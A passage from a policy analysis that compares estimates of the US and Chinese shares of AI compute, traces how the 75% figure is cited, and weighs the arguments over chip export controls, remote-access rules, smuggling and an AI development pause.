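This figure is the size of the market, not an estimate of what Chinese companies use, but it is large compared with the compute they own. If they rented a tenth of it, they would gain access to 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China. Together with the chips in China, including smuggled ones, they could then use 12 or 13% of the world's compute.

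Even a perfect count of compute use would not show whose AI models benefit. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. For example, when an American company runs a Chinese model on rented chips in Virginia, the compute is American by location, ownership and use.

### The estimates side by side

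The American shares are all between 71% and 78%, even though they measure different things. China's range from 5% to 18%, depending mostly on whether they include smuggled chips and whether they are based on the number of chips or their performance. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives only a ratio, an American advantage of nine to one, which is between the imports explorer's 7.2 to one and the roughly 13 to one that the owners explorer implies.

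| Source | What it counts | Date | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Hosted: 16-bit performance of known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Visuals for Humans | Hosted: the same measure, later version of the database | By February 2026 | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Epoch AI, Chip Imports | Hosted: compute since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| 何 | Hosted: new compute only | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given |
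| 何 | Hosted: number of chips | October 2026 | Not given | About 18% |
| Epoch AI, Chip Owners | Owned, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | Owned, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Not calculated | 8.5% (7–13%) |

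## How the figure is used in arguments about the race and export controls

People well outside AI hardware research now cite the estimate, and its wording has changed. The abstract of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the US share at about 75% "of total performance in our dataset". A heading in the paper's executive summary reads "The United States hosts 75% of AI supercomputers", which omits the dataset and sounds like a count of machines.

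Later writers took the figure from Epoch AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters are in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is "deployed" in the country. In February 2026, the bank MUFG wrote that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute".

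Applying the three-quarters figure from Epoch AI's sample to the whole world makes little difference to the American share, because Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records is 72%. The claim that the United States "controls" that share is harder to defend, because the figure is based on where the supercomputers are located.

MUFG credits both Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but the chart notes in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, also from February 2026, keep the caveats about low coverage and Chinese lower bounds. The chart data also give a different split. For March 2025, the month of the 75% estimate, they put the United States at about 66% and China at about 20%. (China's total for that month is missing, but those for December 2024 and July 2025 are almost the same.)

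The Federal Reserve added up every reported cluster, so it probably kept some Chinese sites that Epoch AI had removed. It also seems to have counted part of Colossus twice. Its American total rises by 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in February 2025, exactly the size of Colossus's second phase, with nothing subtracted for the first. Correcting that would lower the American share by another two points. Calculations from Epoch AI's data can therefore differ by about ten points, depending on which entries they keep.

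Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted in September that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). To raise its share from 72% to 80%, the country would need more than 80% of all new compute.

### The chip rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered global licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

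Policy towards China then changed direction several times. The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200. A January 2026 rule let BIS license such sales case by case. The rule capped them at half the volume shipped to US customers and required applicants to certify that the exports wouldn't reduce American supply. The chips went through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

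China seems to have received far fewer AI chips than the US government licensed for sale there. The government approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If those were all H200s, they would have increased the compute in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, by almost half. But Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese orders, that is about 90,000 H200s. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed in November that the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

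On 19 November a new BIS rule on remote access took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's newer B300 about 60,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 200 B300s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

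Chipmakers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues also expect more legislation. The November rule regulates who uses chips, so a share based on where chips are located can't show whether the rule works.

### The argument for controls

The usual argument for export controls has three premises and a conclusion:

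1. More compute makes for more capable AI.
2. The United States has several times as much compute as China.
3. Export controls preserve that gap.
4. The government should therefore keep the controls or tighten them.

The 75% estimate supports only the second premise, which is the most secure of the three. Every estimate of hosted or owned compute gives the United States a large lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, uses a measure more favorable to China, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It still projects a US lead of six or seven to one in 2027 without stricter enforcement.

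### Does more compute mean better AI?

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calls this growth a major driver of better AI. But a country with a fifth of the compute won't necessarily have AI that is only a fifth as good, and it may still be able to train the largest models.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that China's smaller total keeps it from training the largest models. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A tenth of Colossus is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the known Chinese systems added up to nearly ten times that in March 2025. China therefore had enough computing power for a training run of record size, if it could gather enough of its chips in one place. A shortage would first affect other work,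 such as the experiments that precede a large run (which the comparison leaves out) and serving the finished model to millions of users.

MUFG presents its model counts as evidence that "Compute Infrastructure Translates to LLM Development", but the counts show only a loose connection. It lists 104 notable language models from the United States and 62 from China, a ratio of 1.7 to one, compared with five to one for compute. Model counts are also a poor measure of quality. RAND concluded in 2025 that Chinese models were closing the gap, and Bresnick reported in 2026 that data centres full of American chips were serving them. With far less compute than their American rivals, Chinese developers have evidently made models that people want to use.

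Developers can also build better models than their own chips would suggest through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This lets them benefit from compute that another company paid for. Supporters of export controls can argue that distillation makes the American lead look smaller than it is, since it depends on someone else building the stronger model first. Opponents can answer that chip controls do nothing to stop it. Both points seem partly right, and counting chips can't settle the disagreement.

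Compute may matter more in future if AI systems do most of the research, because a country with more chips can run more of these AI researchers. Total compute would then be a better guide to progress than it was when people did the work. Rhodium Group describes the main disagreement as one about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage, and they think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others regard self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, and on that view a compute lead is less urgent to protect.

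### Did the controls create the lead?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the American lead mainly to the country's dominance in cloud computing and AI development. Its dataset fits that explanation, since the United States already had about 70% of the recorded performance at the start of 2019, nearly four years before the first chip controls. The fall in China's share after 2022 is too doubtful to count as evidence against this explanation.

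Epoch AI's paper predicted that the American lead would last at least six years, partly because the United States controls important parts of the chip supply chain. The United States could stay ahead, though, while its share falls below 75%. In a Federal Reserve tally of announced projects outside China, it has about 85% of the capacity planned to be running by the end of 2027, but only 54% of the total for 2030, which includes smaller projects without a date. Many of these projects will never open, and American companies may own some of the foreign ones. But if every project opened, the share of compute located in the United States would fall sharply without any gain by China.

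Export controls can still greatly affect what happens next. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule could let China import up to a million chips, which would give its AI companies about four times more computing power than China's own chip production that year.

Enforcement is the weak point of the controls. Asked about smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). If smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, the controls raised China's costs and reduced its supply but did not cut it off.

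### The self-reliance objection

Opponents of tighter controls argue that if China is cut off from American chips, it will learn to make its own. Epoch AI replies that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That shows how far China is from replacing Nvidia today, but the objection is about how fast Chinese production will grow, and a small starting point doesn't rule out fast growth.

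Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2030 allow a better test. In one, the Trump administration lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the hyperscalers. In the other, it enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

| Policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
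|---|---|---|
| Rental through American hyperscalers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the objection is entirely correct, Chinese production grows fast under strict controls and slowly without them, and the ratio in 2030 is five to one under either policy. Strict controls would have gained the United States nothing by then, and China would have the stronger chip industry afterward. If Chinese production instead grows at the same rate under both policies, strict controls leave a much wider gap. The case for controls therefore depends on how much they speed up Chinese chipmaking.

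Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. Beijing has pursued self-reliance even when American chips were available. Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China in March 2026 while it waited for the Chinese government to approve imports. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance if American policy remains inconsistent.

### Do chips for China come out of American supply?

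IFP's argument against making H200s for China relies directly on the 75% figure. An AI chip needs a processor wafer, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and all three were scarce in 2026. Customers wanted three times as many of TSMC's most advanced wafers as it could make, and the three main memory manufacturers had sold out for the year. Capacity used to make an H200 for China therefore can't be used to make another chip. IFP reasons that, since roughly 75% of AI compute is in the United States, the other chip would almost certainly have gone to an American customer.

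Making H200s uses memory that could go into Nvidia's faster B200s. An H200 needs six memory stacks and a B200 needs eight of the same kind, so the stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so those 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times the total performance of the 100,000 H200s.

That 1.7 is the American loss only if all the lost B200s would have gone to American customers. If 75% would have, the United States loses about 1.3 times what China gains. The two are equal at an American share of 59%, and the share is higher than that even in the Federal Reserve's data. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the 75% being accurate. Strictly, it depends on the American share of new orders, and one estimate puts the American share of compute added in early 2026 at 78%.

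Shipping AI chips to China affects the race more by adding to China's compute than by reducing the supply for American customers. A shipment of 100,000 H200s would add about 5% to the compute China had at the end of 2025, while the United States would lose less than 1% of its own.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s to China would deprive American buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But IFP noted that the price offered to China was lower than online prices in the United States, where some customers might have bought at $27,000. Its stronger conclusion about new production depends on factories running at full capacity, and would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

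### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in his written testimony for the December hearing (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Earlier in the year he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Rhodium Group adds the strategic argument that sales keep China dependent on American compute and give Washington leverage.

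Epoch AI estimates the share of AI supercomputer capacity located in the United States, while Huang's argument concerns the share of the world's compute that runs on American chips. Selling an H200 to China lowers the first share but may raise the second. Someone who thinks the second matters more could accept the 75% estimate and still favour sales.

Huang also says America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Selling old stock fits that position, but if IFP is right about the factories, making new H200s for China while American customers wait for B200s is harder to reconcile with it. The leverage argument also has a weakness, because Washington can stop future deliveries but the chips it has already let through will keep working.

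Nvidia has a financial interest in export controls. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

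### Does a large lead leave room to slow down?

The compute gap also comes up in the debate about whether to slow AI development for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed speed limits on frontier development in the November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic and its allies believe the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Tighter chip controls are meant to make China slow down. Parrack's ratio of nine to one comes from an article on this question.

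The gap in compute can be expressed as time by assuming a growth rate. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide AI chip sales, China would close a five-to-one gap in about 21 months and a nine-to-one gap in about 29. It would close a three-to-one gap, Rhodium Group's lowest figure for 2030, in about 14 months.

These times are a poor guide to how long American developers could safely pause. Companies could keep installing chips during a pause in training, so the compute gap might not shrink at all. But the gap in capability could close much sooner, because Chinese developers don't need equal compute to match a model that has stopped improving. A large compute lead makes it easier for the United States to catch up after a pause, but doesn't guarantee that it would stay ahead during one.

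### What should follow

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the American lead fragile and want democracies to build data centres faster, as a coalition that shares energy, capital and supply chains. This proposal has little to do with restricting China. In their financial model, which covers construction, operating costs, taxes and revenue, the time it takes to get a site running matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, a bigger loss than if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking of countries, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

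Rhodium Group focuses on enforcement, arguing that Washington has to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access first, whether it then sells chips to China or restricts them, because Chinese firms that can get chips or rent them unofficially have little reason to accept American terms. It thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, with the administration afraid of Chinese retaliation and getting conflicting advice from its technology advisers.
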